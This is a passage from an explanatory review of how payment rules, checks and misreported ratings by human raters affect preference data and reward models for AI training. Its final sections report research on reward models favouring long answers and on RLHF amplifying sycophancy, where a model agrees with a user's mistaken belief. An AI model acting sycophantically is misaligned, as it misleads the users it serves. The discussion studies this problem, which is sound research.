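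In this mechanism, the developer chooses the combined opinion closest to everyone's reports, and each rater pays for moving it away from the others' reports. With squared distances, for example, the chosen opinion is the average of the reports. Suppose one rater's true opinion is 60 percent and the other nine raters' is 20 percent. If everyone is honest, the average is 24 percent. If she claims 100 percent, it rises to 28 percent. Moving the result closer to her true opinion is worth 0.027 to her, but her charge rises by 0.043, leaving her 0.016 worse off.

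More generally, if a rater's opinion is p and she reports r, she loses (r − p)²/n overall, where n is the number of raters. As with scoring rules, she loses very little from a small lie, and here the loss also shrinks as the group grows. Among 1,000 raters, misreporting by 0.4 would lose her 0.00016. The benefit of exaggerating shrinks too, but a rater who exaggerates because she misreads the rule would never notice such a small penalty.

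Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or that AI companies could impose it through negative payments. A developer could instead pay each rater a fixed fee and deduct the charge from it. Raters might think the charge is unfair, because people with unusual opinions move the result the most and so pay the most. In the ten-rater example, the honest rater who believes 60 percent pays about 80 times as much as each of the others.

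### Organisations that share a model

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as departments of a company or hospitals in one city, that share the cost of a single model. Each group submits its size and a reward model describing its preferences. The developer then trains the shared model to maximize the groups' total value minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

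They prove that without payments, a group can gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least, whatever the other groups report. This holds if the group places some value on every answer and prefers some to others. A version of the VCG charge that accounts for the penalty makes honesty a dominant strategy.

To calculate the charges, the developer must know what model it would have trained without each group's feedback, which could require one extra training run per group. It could save money by using versions of the model saved during the main run, but then honesty would no longer be guaranteed to be each group's best strategy. Stopping the extra runs early would preserve that guarantee, but some groups might receive money instead of paying it.

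Training also involves errors, and Sun and colleagues show that small errors create only small gains from lying. They expect groups to be honest when finding the best lie would cost more than it could earn. The auction experiments give reason to doubt this, because people there overbid, wrongly thinking they had found a profitable lie.

A developer can't avoid this difficulty by designing a simpler charge. Sun and colleagues prove that, for common training rules, any payment rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The developer can add a fixed fee or explain the charge better, but the incentives must stay the same.

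### Using a median instead of a charge

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings and try to do without them. They first show that with k raters, any strategy-proof method without payments must in the worst case produce a model with at most 1/k of the best possible average value.

The proof uses a voting theorem to show that such a method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. Suppose there are ten raters and the method follows the first. It might choose a model worth 1 to her and nothing to the other nine, for an average of 0.1, even though another model is worth almost 1 to all ten. VCG avoids this loss by using payments to discourage lying.

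To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters value a model by adding up known features, such as detail and warmth, and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much weight she gives to each feature.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Take the median rater's weight for each feature.
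4. Choose the model that does best if the true medians are the least favourable ones within those ranges.

Suppose five raters give warmth weights of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8. The average and the median are both 4. If the last rater claims 80, the average jumps to 18.4 but the median stays at 4. She can move the median only by claiming less than 4, which would push it further from the 8 she wants.

Raters may still have a small reason to lie because the algorithm has to estimate the weights. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying halves when she makes four times as many comparisons. The chosen model approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, provided the median stays close to the average. If three raters don't care about warmth and two care about it a great deal, the median is zero, well below the average.

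The median has an advantage over VCG when raters misunderstand the rule. Under VCG, a rater who wrongly thinks exaggerating will benefit her can still change the model, even though she pays for it. Under a median, the four raters on either side of the middle could all exaggerate in the direction they lean without changing the result.

| Proposal | What participants have to grasp | What the researchers tested |
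|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | The charge outweighs the benefit of exaggerating | Reward models trained on existing ratings of summaries |
| Sun and colleagues | The same, or at least that a profitable lie isn't worth looking for | Simulated groups with different priorities, such as harmlessness and humour |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Exaggerating has almost no effect on the result | Nothing, because the results are proofs |

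### Doctors and psychologists who misreport

Some of the best evidence on how people treat strategy-proof rules when the stakes are high comes from systems that match applicants to training programmes. Many use deferred acceptance, in which applicants rank programmes and a computer applies to each applicant's first choice. A programme holds on to its favourite applicants so far but can drop them for later ones it prefers. The computer then applies to each rejected applicant's next choice, where she can displace someone in the same way. An applicant can therefore rank a programme that is unlikely to take her first without hurting her chances at the others. Rees-Jones contrasts this with an older method that makes each round's admissions final, so an applicant rejected by her first choice may find her second already full.

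A deferred acceptance algorithm matches US medical graduates with hospitals for training. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) recruited 1,714 of these graduates shortly after the deadline for submitting their real lists. Each participant ranked five imaginary hospitals, knowing that a match would earn them a gift card worth $7.50 to $50, depending on the hospital. The experiment used the same kind of algorithm, so the best strategy was to rank the hospitals by the value of their gift cards. The roughly 23 percent who didn't do this earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the others, though part of the gap reflects test scores that the experimenters had randomly assigned.

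Distrust of the organisers can't explain much of this, since 97 percent of the students trusted them to run the real match honestly. Students who had taken advice from the match's official website were about 10 percentage points more likely to rank the hospitals correctly, after accounting for other differences. Advice from other students made no clear difference.

Hassidim and colleagues found similar mistakes in real applications to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. Some programmes offered both funded and unfunded places, which applicants could rank separately. The funding was prestigious and unconditional, so hardly anyone should have preferred an unfunded place. But of 704 lists that included an unfunded place at such a programme, 137 (19.5 percent) put it above the funded one or left the funded one out. The organisers had explained in many ways that it was safe to rank honestly.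 Hassidim and colleagues think game-form misconception is the most likely cause. *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* (2021), the published version, reports that weaker applicants made these mistakes more often.

Surveys of medical students show a similar pattern. Hassidim and colleagues report that in Rees-Jones's survey of US match applicants (*Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, 2016), 17 percent of the 579 respondents said their list didn't reflect their true preferences, though only 5 percent gave strategic reasons. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, found that 63 percent of 140 students at one US medical school expected their perception of their own competitiveness to have at least a moderate influence on their rankings.

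Most applicants in these studies still reported honestly, or at least made no detectable mistake. But they had months to learn the rules and strong reasons to get them right. Raters would probably have less time and weaker reasons, and under VCG they would also have to understand a charge that depends on everyone else's reports.

### Explaining why honesty is safe

A better explanation might help. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024), Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues gave 542 people one of five descriptions of the same matching system. Participants then played ten paid rounds against three computerised players and took a test of whether they understood that honesty was safe. None of the descriptions included advice on how to play.

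| Description | Score on the test | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Standard steps of the algorithm | 56% | 56% |
| Steps arranged as a "menu" | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| "Menu" without the steps | 71% | 59% |

In the menu descriptions, the other players' rankings determine the menu of prizes a participant can get, and she then receives the one she ranked highest. Her own ranking can't change the menu, so she has no reason to lie. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) set out the theory behind this approach.

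Learning how the algorithm worked did not help people see why honesty was safe. Of the people who learned the standard steps, 76 percent worked out a result without a mistake on their first attempt, yet the group's test scores were close to those of people who had learned almost nothing. The short menu description improved understanding much more but raised honest play only modestly.

Understanding seemed to matter only once it was fairly complete. People who scored below about 75 percent on the test ranked the prizes honestly around half the time, whether their scores were low or middling. Most people who scored higher ranked them honestly 80 to 100 percent of the time. The high scorers may also have been more careful in general, so better teaching might not increase honest ranking as much.

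A developer could describe VCG as a menu too. The other raters' statements set a price for each model, and each rater gets the model that is worth the most to her after subtracting its price. In the earlier example, A would cost the A supporter 4 and B would cost her nothing. She can easily see that she shouldn't pay 4 for something worth 3 to her, and that claiming 5 wouldn't lower the price. Nobody appears to have tried this wording on raters.

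### Who wants to steer the model?

Most paid raters probably have little reason to steer a model, because they may never use it and each is one of many. Charging them could even make their reports less honest. Suppose the rater who believes 60 percent in the ten-rater example doesn't care what the model does. She can avoid the charge by reporting 20 percent like everyone else. The charge encourages honesty only if she values the result as the theory assumes. Otherwise, it rewards her for hiding an unusual judgement, much as paying for agreement would.

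Some raters do have a stake in how the model behaves. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might misreport to promote political or social views they share. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) gives the example of navigation apps that learn from their users' feedback on routes. A driver might rate a route past her house as terrible to keep traffic away.

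The temptation to exaggerate is probably stronger in public consultations about how a model should behave, where campaign groups can organise thousands of responses. A charge would suit these consultations badly because people would have to pay to express an influential opinion, the rich could afford to state higher values, and groups that coordinated could avoid paying. Using the median response would limit what any one person could achieve by exaggerating, but a campaign that supplied more than half the participants could still move it. The developer would therefore need to control who takes part, perhaps by inviting people at random.

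VCG seems best suited to a few organisations sharing a model, as Sun and colleagues propose. Hospitals, for example, have a lot to gain from steering the model, and they can pay someone to work out whether exaggerating is worthwhile. The developer would still have to stop them from agreeing on their reports in advance.

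## Which checks and bonuses work for raters who compare AI answers?

Most paid raters have little to gain from steering a model, but they can save a lot of time by not reading the answers. Companies mainly respond by checking some of the work, and some schemes add a bonus for raters who pass. Golden questions, which have known answers, help identify careless raters, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether a bonus for passing them makes raters more careful. The checks can count an honest but unusual preference as a mistake, and a rater who copies her choices from a chatbot may pass them all.

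### How companies pay and check raters

AI training work in 2026 usually pays by the hour. On 5 December, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour, but this includes specialists such as programmers, and actual pay may differ. Researchers can pay far less. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid people $12 an hour to match quotes about vaccination with themes, and tested them with four items that earlier labellers had strongly agreed on. Crowd workers often earn a fixed amount per task instead, which encourages them to answer even when they are unsure (Shah and Zhou, *Double or Nothing*, 2014).

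News reports give some idea of how the largest companies check raters' work. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT users' prompts, summarise what each user wants, then rate and critique several answers. According to a follow-up report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), some contractors on OpenAI projects also review other contractors' work.

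凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, follows Katya, a writer who found work through Mercor, a company that supplies workers to AI developers. She had to install monitoring software, and other workers reviewed what she produced. Nobody told her whose AI she was training. Her first project stopped two days after she joined and was later cancelled. Her next job was to judge how well a chatbot followed users' instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

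Losing access to work matters more to someone in her position than losing a small bonus. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union Communications Workers of America, covers loss of access to work, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. A rater who doesn't know how the company scores her can't misread the payment rule, but she will probably guess what the company wants, and she may guess wrong.

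Checking people only after they finish can be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret the word "they", researchers paid 41 crowd workers but discarded the answers of 23, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93.

### A bonus for passing hidden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model how a company could use checks to set pay. They say current practice relies on an honour code or cumbersome expert checks. In their model, the company inspects n of a rater's answers, estimates how careful she was, and adds a bonus to her base pay if the estimate passes a statistical test. She knows the rule and decides how much effort the bonus is worth.

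Extra checks help less than expected, because raters can respond by being less careful. Suppose the bonus requires getting at least 80 percent of the checks right. A rater who averages 90 percent has about a 96 percent chance of passing with 20 checks and a 99.9 percent chance with 100. But with 100 checks, she could let her accuracy slip to 87 percent and still pass about 98 percent of the time.

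Liu and colleagues prove that when raters adjust their effort, the chance that a suitably careful rater misses the bonus can fall only about as fast as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. At that rate, going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the chance by a little more than half. If effort were fixed, the chance would fall exponentially as n grew.

The company could instead pay a small amount for each checked answer that is right. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares both schemes with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful each rater is. When the company pays per right answer, its shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n. That is faster than with a pass mark, and no other kind of contract can do better. But Liu and colleagues note that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over how much effort raters put in.

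They draw two criteria for golden questions from their model:

- The answer should be highly certain. If careful people would split evenly, a wrong answer says nothing about effort.
- The question should look like the rest of the work. Otherwise, raters can save their effort for the questions that count.

To find such questions, they suggest using a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, selecting the pairs where the prediction is most certain, and having experts filter them. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the predictions matched the recorded choices for more than 90 percent of the pairs in the top tenth by certainty.

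They tested the second criterion with 90 people on Prolific, each of whom chose the safer of two answers in nine pairs. Two pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half the participants saw golden questions that looked like all the others, while the rest saw the same two questions with an added instruction, such as to select Response 1. The table shows how accurate people were on the other seven pairs.

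| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated careful from careless people somewhat better. But each person judged only seven other pairs, so even the larger difference is less than one answer per person. All the participants could earn the bonus, so the experiment tests how well golden questions detect carelessness, not whether the bonus reduces it. Two questions are too few for real use, because someone choosing at random would pass a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred questions.

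### Asking the same rater twice

When it isn't certain which answer in a pair is better, a company can check a rater by comparing her choice with an expert's, or by showing her the same pair again later to see whether she chooses the same answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* works out when repeating the question is more informative than asking an expert.

Suppose a rater reads a share η of her pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. In the model, these are her chances of a match:

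with an expert: ½ + ½ηc

with her own earlier choice: ½ + ½η(1 − δ)

c measures how strongly raters and experts lean towards the same answers. For a single pair, it is 4(p − ½)(e − ½), where p is the chance that a careful rater prefers answer A and e is the chance that an expert does. The other term, δ, measures how often a careful rater is inconsistent. Repeats are more informative when 1 − δ is larger than the average c. In the table's example, a careful rater repeats her choice 90 percent of the time, so δ is 0.2.

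| Check | Matches if always careful | Matches if careful 80% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, where raters and experts both split 70–30 | 58.0% | 56.4% | 1.6 points |
| Expert, where both split 95–5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | 8.1 points |
| Same rater again | 90.0% | 82.0% | 8.0 points |

Expert review works about as well as repetition when nearly everyone agrees. On closer calls, careful and careless raters both disagree with the expert so often that it is hard to tell them apart.

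Three of the four real datasets in the paper consisted mostly of close calls. Even under very favourable assumptions, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 answers per rater to judge her reliably. If a rater compares 1,000 pairs a week and the company assesses her weekly, the company might do better to hire the experts as raters, but it would then have to decide how to check them.

Whether it helps to show raters the same pair twice depends on why they split 70–30. If 70 percent of raters firmly prefer A and 30 percent firmly prefer B, each will repeat her choice. But if every rater is torn and picks A 70 percent of the time she sees the pair, she will repeat her choice only 58 percent of the time, no more often than she matches the expert. Repeats are therefore most useful when raters differ from one another more than they vary in their own choices.

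The model also assumes that careless raters choose at random. But a rater who reads neither answer and always picks the longer one will be perfectly consistent. Swapping the order of the answers would expose someone who always picks the one on the left, but not someone who always picks the longer one. A careless rater might also remember her earlier choice and repeat it if she sees the same pair again too soon.

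### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou let people skip questions to discourage guessing. In their example, a worker's reward starts at 10 cents and doubles for each of three golden questions she gets right. It stays the same if she skips one and falls to zero if she gets any wrong. Because a right answer doubles the reward, answering is worthwhile whenever she is more than 50 percent sure.

That cutoff is no use for comparing two answers, because a rater is always at least 50 percent sure of one of them. If the company wants her to skip unless she is 75 percent sure, the rule has to multiply her reward by 1/0.75, or 4/3, for each correct answer. With a starting reward of 27 cents and three golden questions, she would earn:

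| Result on the golden questions | Reward |
|---|---|
| Three right | 64 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 48 cents |
| One right, two skipped | 36 cents |
| Three skipped | 27 cents |
| Any wrong | 0 cents |

If she is 60 percent sure of an answer, giving it multiplies her expected reward by 0.6 × 4/3, or 0.8, so she should skip. If she is 90 percent sure, answering multiplies her expected reward by 1.2, so she should answer. She doesn't know which questions are golden, so she has to reason this way about all of them.

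The rule also pays very little for random clicking. Someone who guesses every time has a one-in-eight chance of earning 64 cents, or 8 cents on average. If the company added up credit for each golden question, with the same maximum, guessing would earn 32 cents on average. Shah and Zhou prove that their rule is the only incentive compatible one that always pays the minimum when a person gets every golden question they attempt wrong.

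An experiment on Mechanical Turk tested a payment rule that let people skip questions, using nine tasks such as labelling images and transcribing speech. People who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered. When several people's answers were combined by majority vote, the error rate was often half that under the ordinary payment rule or lower, for the same money or less. But people under the ordinary rule could not skip, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payments from the effect of being able to skip.

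Shah and Zhou write that people can't be expected to understand a rule completely when they use it for only a handful of tasks and a few dollars at most. They would not have expected moderate changes in the amounts to affect their results much. They think incentive compatibility matters in the long run, once workers have had time to look for ways to game the rule. The auction experiments are a reason to doubt this too, since people kept overbidding after dozens of rounds.

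Even a rater who understands the rule may not follow it. If she is 90 percent sure of each golden answer, she earns 47 cents on average by answering all three, but she has a 27 percent chance of earning nothing. A cautious person might skip all three for a guaranteed 27 cents. The rule also assumes that every question has one correct answer. If raters skipped all the close comparisons, the developer would lose the ones that show where people are divided.

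### Why "some answers are checked" is easier to follow

To follow the double-or-nothing rule, a rater has to estimate how sure she is and compare that with a cutoff. Under a scoring rule, she has to weigh two payoffs by their probabilities. With golden questions, she only has to understand that any answer might count, so she should take care over all of them. She doesn't need to know the number of checks or the pass mark.

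Nobody appears to have tested how well raters understand each of these schemes, but research on other tasks suggests that simple ones work better. In *Experimental methods*, Gneezy argues that complicated incentives can make it unclear what people are supposed to do, and can produce worse data than a plain question with no payment for accuracy. As one example, he cites Charness and colleagues, who found no clear difference between men's and women's attitudes to risk when each person worked through a list of ten choices between gambles, but found that women were clearly more cautious when each person made just one of those choices. In a study by Shaw, Horton and Chen, online workers also judged content more accurately when told that honesty pays than under a scoring rule.

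Larger bonuses may not make up for a confusing rule. Gneezy describes an experiment in Nairobi in which Enke and colleagues offered people more than a month's pay for avoiding common errors of reasoning. The participants spent 40 percent longer on the problems but did hardly any better.

The easier schemes can still reward the wrong behaviour, as this table shows.

| Scheme | What the rater has to grasp | Who can do well without giving an honest judgement |
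|---|---|---|
| Golden questions or expert review | Any answer might count | Someone who predicts what the checker wants |
| Repeated questions | Some pairs will come back | Someone who follows a fixed habit |
| Pay for agreement | Her pay depends on her colleagues' choices | Someone who guesses the majority view |
| Double or nothing | How sure she is, and the cutoff for answering | Someone who predicts what the checker wants |

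### When an honest answer counts as a mistake

A golden question measures whether a rater agrees with whoever wrote the answer key. Suppose a company uses ten and requires nine correct answers. A careful rater whose taste matches the key on 95 percent of such questions will pass about 91 percent of the time, while an equally careful rater who matches it on 80 percent will pass only 38 percent of the time. To keep her job, the second rater has to start choosing the answers she thinks the company prefers.

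Hiding the golden questions makes raters careful throughout their work, but it also makes this problem worse. A rater with unusual tastes can't tell which answers the company will check, so she has a reason to guess its preference on every pair instead of reporting her own.

Raters can disagree even when a question seems clear. In the Prolific experiment, one of the ordinary pairs responds to a request for ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One answer says there are no legal ways, and the other suggests options such as using works in the public domain. Raters had to choose the safer answer. They might see the second as encouraging piracy, or as harmless and more accurate.

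Choosing golden questions with a reward model also risks perpetuating earlier raters' biases. If the model has learned from those raters to score long answers higher, it may assign its highest confidence to pairs in which one answer is much longer. Raters who share that bias would then pass more easily, and their choices would help train the next reward model. Experts who filter the questions could remove some of these pairs if they don't share the bias.

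A company could limit golden questions to factual errors and clear breaches of instructions. Raters might eventually notice that the company never checks their choices on matters of taste and stop reading those pairs carefully. The company could check these choices with repeated questions, because a rater can pass with any preference as long as it is stable.

Using both checks would also help explain why a rater got a golden question wrong. If she makes the same choice when she sees the question again, she is probably not clicking at random. She may have a real preference, or she may have misunderstood the guidelines. The company could ask her to explain the choice before dropping her from the project.

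Some raters have motives that a small bonus won't change. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, to sabotage the models. Golden questions should catch a rater who always picks the worst answer, since that rater will fail nearly all of them.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can also save time by pasting both answers into a chatbot and copying its choice. The developer then pays for a human judgement but gets a chatbot's, which it could have obtained itself for almost nothing.

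There are no good estimates of how many raters use chatbots when comparing answers, but crowd workers commonly use them for written work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 percent of crowd workers used chatbots to produce text. They also surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed it more often, which suggests that others had missed it. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

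Mercor told Cox that its contracts ban using chatbots to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Reviewers on OpenAI projects look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. Their instructions forbid automated detectors as unreliable. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern and must not tell people why they are under suspicion. Withholding the reasons makes it harder for cheats to adapt, but someone wrongly suspected can't answer the charge. Velutharambath and colleagues warn against punishing people on such uncertain evidence. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot use, 17 had rejected people's work and 7 had withheld payment.

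A click on answer A or B contains no text to examine for signs of chatbot use. The other checks may not help much either. A chatbot will probably get most golden questions right, especially if a reward model chose them for having obvious answers. It will often make the same choice when given the same pair again, and raters who use similar chatbots will agree with one another. Bonuses based on these scores might therefore go to the raters who read the least.

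Zhang and colleagues modified peer-based scoring to address this problem. Their version subtracts raters' agreement on unrelated pairs of answers, counting only pairs where a chatbot made the same choice, so copying the chatbot should earn nothing.

Suppose the developer runs a chatbot on the pairs and keeps those for which it chose A. Most people also prefer A on 70 percent of these pairs and prefer B on the rest, and nine in ten honest raters side with the majority on each pair. Two honest raters match 82 percent of the time on the same pair and 55 percent of the time on different pairs, so each scores the difference, 0.27, on average. A rater who copies the chatbot says A every time. She matches an honest rater 66 percent of the time and another copier 100 percent of the time, whether they rate the same pair or different pairs, so she scores zero on average.

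Zhang and colleagues checked their assumptions on two sets of subjective human judgements and five language models. The method requires people's answers to contain shared information that a chatbot's answers do not explain, and they did, at least when the developer and the cheats used the same model. The researchers simulated the cheats and added them to the data. The method worked well against cheats who copied or guessed on some questions and answered the rest honestly. Someone who reads the answers and then decides when to follow the chatbot is harder to catch, and Zhang and colleagues think that catching them may require many questions with known answers.

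A low score doesn't prove that a rater cheated, because an honest rater whose choices always matched the chatbot's would also score zero. The developer could use the scores to decide whose work to check more closely, but automatically cutting pay for low scores would give honest raters a reason to disagree with the chatbot on purpose.

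## What do misreported preferences do to a trained model?

The harm to a trained model depends more on the pattern of misreports than on their number. If raters reverse their choices at random, the reward model usually still ranks answers in the right order. If their errors consistently favor certain answers, the model can learn the wrong order, and more data will only make it learn that order more precisely. Researchers have mostly studied this by adding errors to existing preference data. None of the experiments in this section involved raters who misread a payment rule, so applying the results to such raters is an inference.

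### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B.

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50 percent chance of choosing either one. If a share p of raters choose A, the formula implies a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), so an answer that 80 percent of raters prefer scores 1.39 more than its rival. The table uses invented figures to show how four kinds of error would change the gap.

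| Error | True share for A | Recorded share for A | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters reverse one choice in ten at random | 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| Raters who are 80 percent sure of A report 70 percent | 80% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Three in ten of those who prefer A choose B | 60% | 42% | 0.41 | −0.32 |
| A is longer, and two in five of those who prefer B choose A because they expect others to like it | 50% | 70% | 0 | 0.85 |

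### Random errors

If a share p of raters prefer answer A and raters reverse a share e of their choices at random, the recorded share for A is (1 − 2e)p + e. The answer that most people prefer still wins as long as e is below one half. A careless rater who flips a coin on a fifth of her pairs reverses only about a tenth of her choices, because the coin matches her real preference half the time.

More data would help the developer measure the 74 percent in the first row precisely, but would not bring it back to 80. Reversed choices also shrink the score gap more for stronger preferences. With one choice in ten reversed, the gap for a 55 percent preference shrinks by a fifth, while the gap for a 99 percent preference shrinks by more than half, from 4.60 to 2.11. The reward model would therefore understate the strongest preferences most, such as a preference for a safe answer over a dangerous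 one, and multiplying every score by the same number would not fix this.

*How Humans Help LLMs* cites estimates that more than 20 percent of the choices in many preference datasets are noise, though noise is hard to separate from honest disagreement.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect of random errors using a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 human choices. He reversed between 10 and 50 percent of the choices, trained reward models on them, and tested the models on unaltered choices. Reversing 10 percent lowered the accuracy of the smaller of his two models by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about 16 percent halved that model's average score gap, and reversing about 33 percent halved the larger model's. For a preference of 80 percent, the formula predicts halving at 22 percent.

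A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss this. Wu found statistical tests that could detect even the 10 percent reversals, but the tests require training several models or having a reference model known to be clean. He also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples, yet nobody noticed the bug until months after release.

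Wu tested the effect on an AI's answers by having a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and using the damaged reward models to pick the best. A clean reward model then scored the picks. The more choices he had reversed, the less the selection helped, and with half of them reversed, it was no better than picking at random. The damaged models' own scores still rose as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer relying on those scores would have seen steady improvement.

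### Errors on close calls

Raters are probably most likely to make mistakes when two answers are close. Wu therefore also reversed every choice in the closest 30 percent of pairs and, separately, in the clearest 30 percent. Reversing the close pairs changed 40 percent of the smaller reward model's preferences, while reversing the clear pairs changed 23 percent. The errors within each group were not random, so they could not cancel out.

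People may not notice such errors even when shown them. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared AI answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the screen showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed the switch 91 percent of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Raters asked to explain a doubtful choice may therefore give a convincing reason for a choice they never made.

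### Understated confidence

A rater who is 80 percent sure that A is better but reports 70 percent still prefers A, so her error does no harm if the developer uses only her choice. If the developer trains on her stated confidence, the learned reward gap between A and B falls from 1.39 to 0.85. On average, moving every report a third of the way towards 50 percent has the same effect as reversing one choice in six at random. The fully informed Pittsburgh students moved their reports almost that far when the true chance was 80 percent.

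Ignoring stated confidence also discards useful information. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained one reward model on wins and losses and another on labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The model trained on wins and losses made 433 errors on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the other made 282.

Developers often convert these labels into fixed numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues describe one method that treats the four labels as preferences of 95, 85, 75 and 65 percent. If a cautious rater chooses the second label instead of the first, the implied reward gap falls from 2.94 to 1.73. Their own method learns from the data how large a gap each label represents. This should correct much of the error if all raters understate their preferences by similar amounts, but not if only some of them do.

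The method was tested with some labels moved up or down one level and, in separate runs, with labels replaced by random ones. The table shows the average RewardBench score. Guessing would score about 50.

| Share of labels changed | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Small errors in stated strength barely mattered, even when they affected every label. But each label was equally likely to move up or down, so many of the errors would have cancelled out. The experiment did not test a pull to the centre, which always weakens the stated preference.

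### When one group misreads the rule

In the third row of the first table, 60 percent of raters prefer A, but three in ten of them choose B by mistake. The other 40 percent report correctly, so A's recorded share falls to 42 percent and the ranking reverses. If all raters had misreported at that rate, A would still have won with 54 percent. When only A's supporters make mistakes, A loses its lead once more than one in six of them misreport.

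This could happen if some raters find a payment rule harder to understand than others do. Suppose response A explains a medical result in plain words and response B gives the statistics. Raters who struggle with numbers might be more likely both to prefer A and to misread a bonus formula, since low numeracy accounted for much of the misreporting among online workers. The reward model would then learn to score statistical answers higher, partly because of how the developer paid the raters.

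Differences between groups of raters cause problems even when everyone is honest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with different types of rater, no method can reliably rank answers by their average score across the types without information about who made each choice.

Suppose 60 percent of raters favour A by a gap of 2 and the rest favour B by a gap of 4. About 54 percent of the recorded choices will be for A, although B has the higher average score. To find such differences, or to check whether one group misreads the rule, a developer needs to record which rater made each choice.

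### Errors that follow the content

In the last row of the first table, half the raters prefer a long answer and half prefer a short one. Two in five of those who prefer the short answer choose the long one anyway, perhaps because they earn a bonus for agreeing with others. If this happens on many pairs, the reward model learns to score long answers 0.85 points higher than short ones. Its scores then reflect what raters expect others to like, even on prompts that no rater has seen.

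Training can then magnify the error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard idealised account in which training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring kind of answer by exp(β × gap), where β measures how hard the developer trains the AI towards high scores. If the AI originally writes long answers half the time, a gap of 0.85 raises that to 70 percent when β is 1 and about 93 percent when β is 3. Without the error, it would have stayed at 50 percent.

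Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than the ones that corrected the mistake.

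Shapira and colleagues then had an AI write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. When there were more answers to choose from, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as their theory predicts. The experiment can't show whether the original raters misreported their preferences, because they may have sincerely liked supportive answers or shared the user's mistake. The researchers suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

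In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reversed choices based on features of the answers, such as their length. They trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from choices without a separate reward model. The table shows how often a small model correctly ranked pairs from a clean version of UltraFeedback.

| Choices reversed | Standard DPO | Corrected version |
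|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 73% |
| 10% | 62% | 67% |
| 20% | 59% | 70% |
| 30% | 55% | 71% |
| 40% | 52% | 71% |

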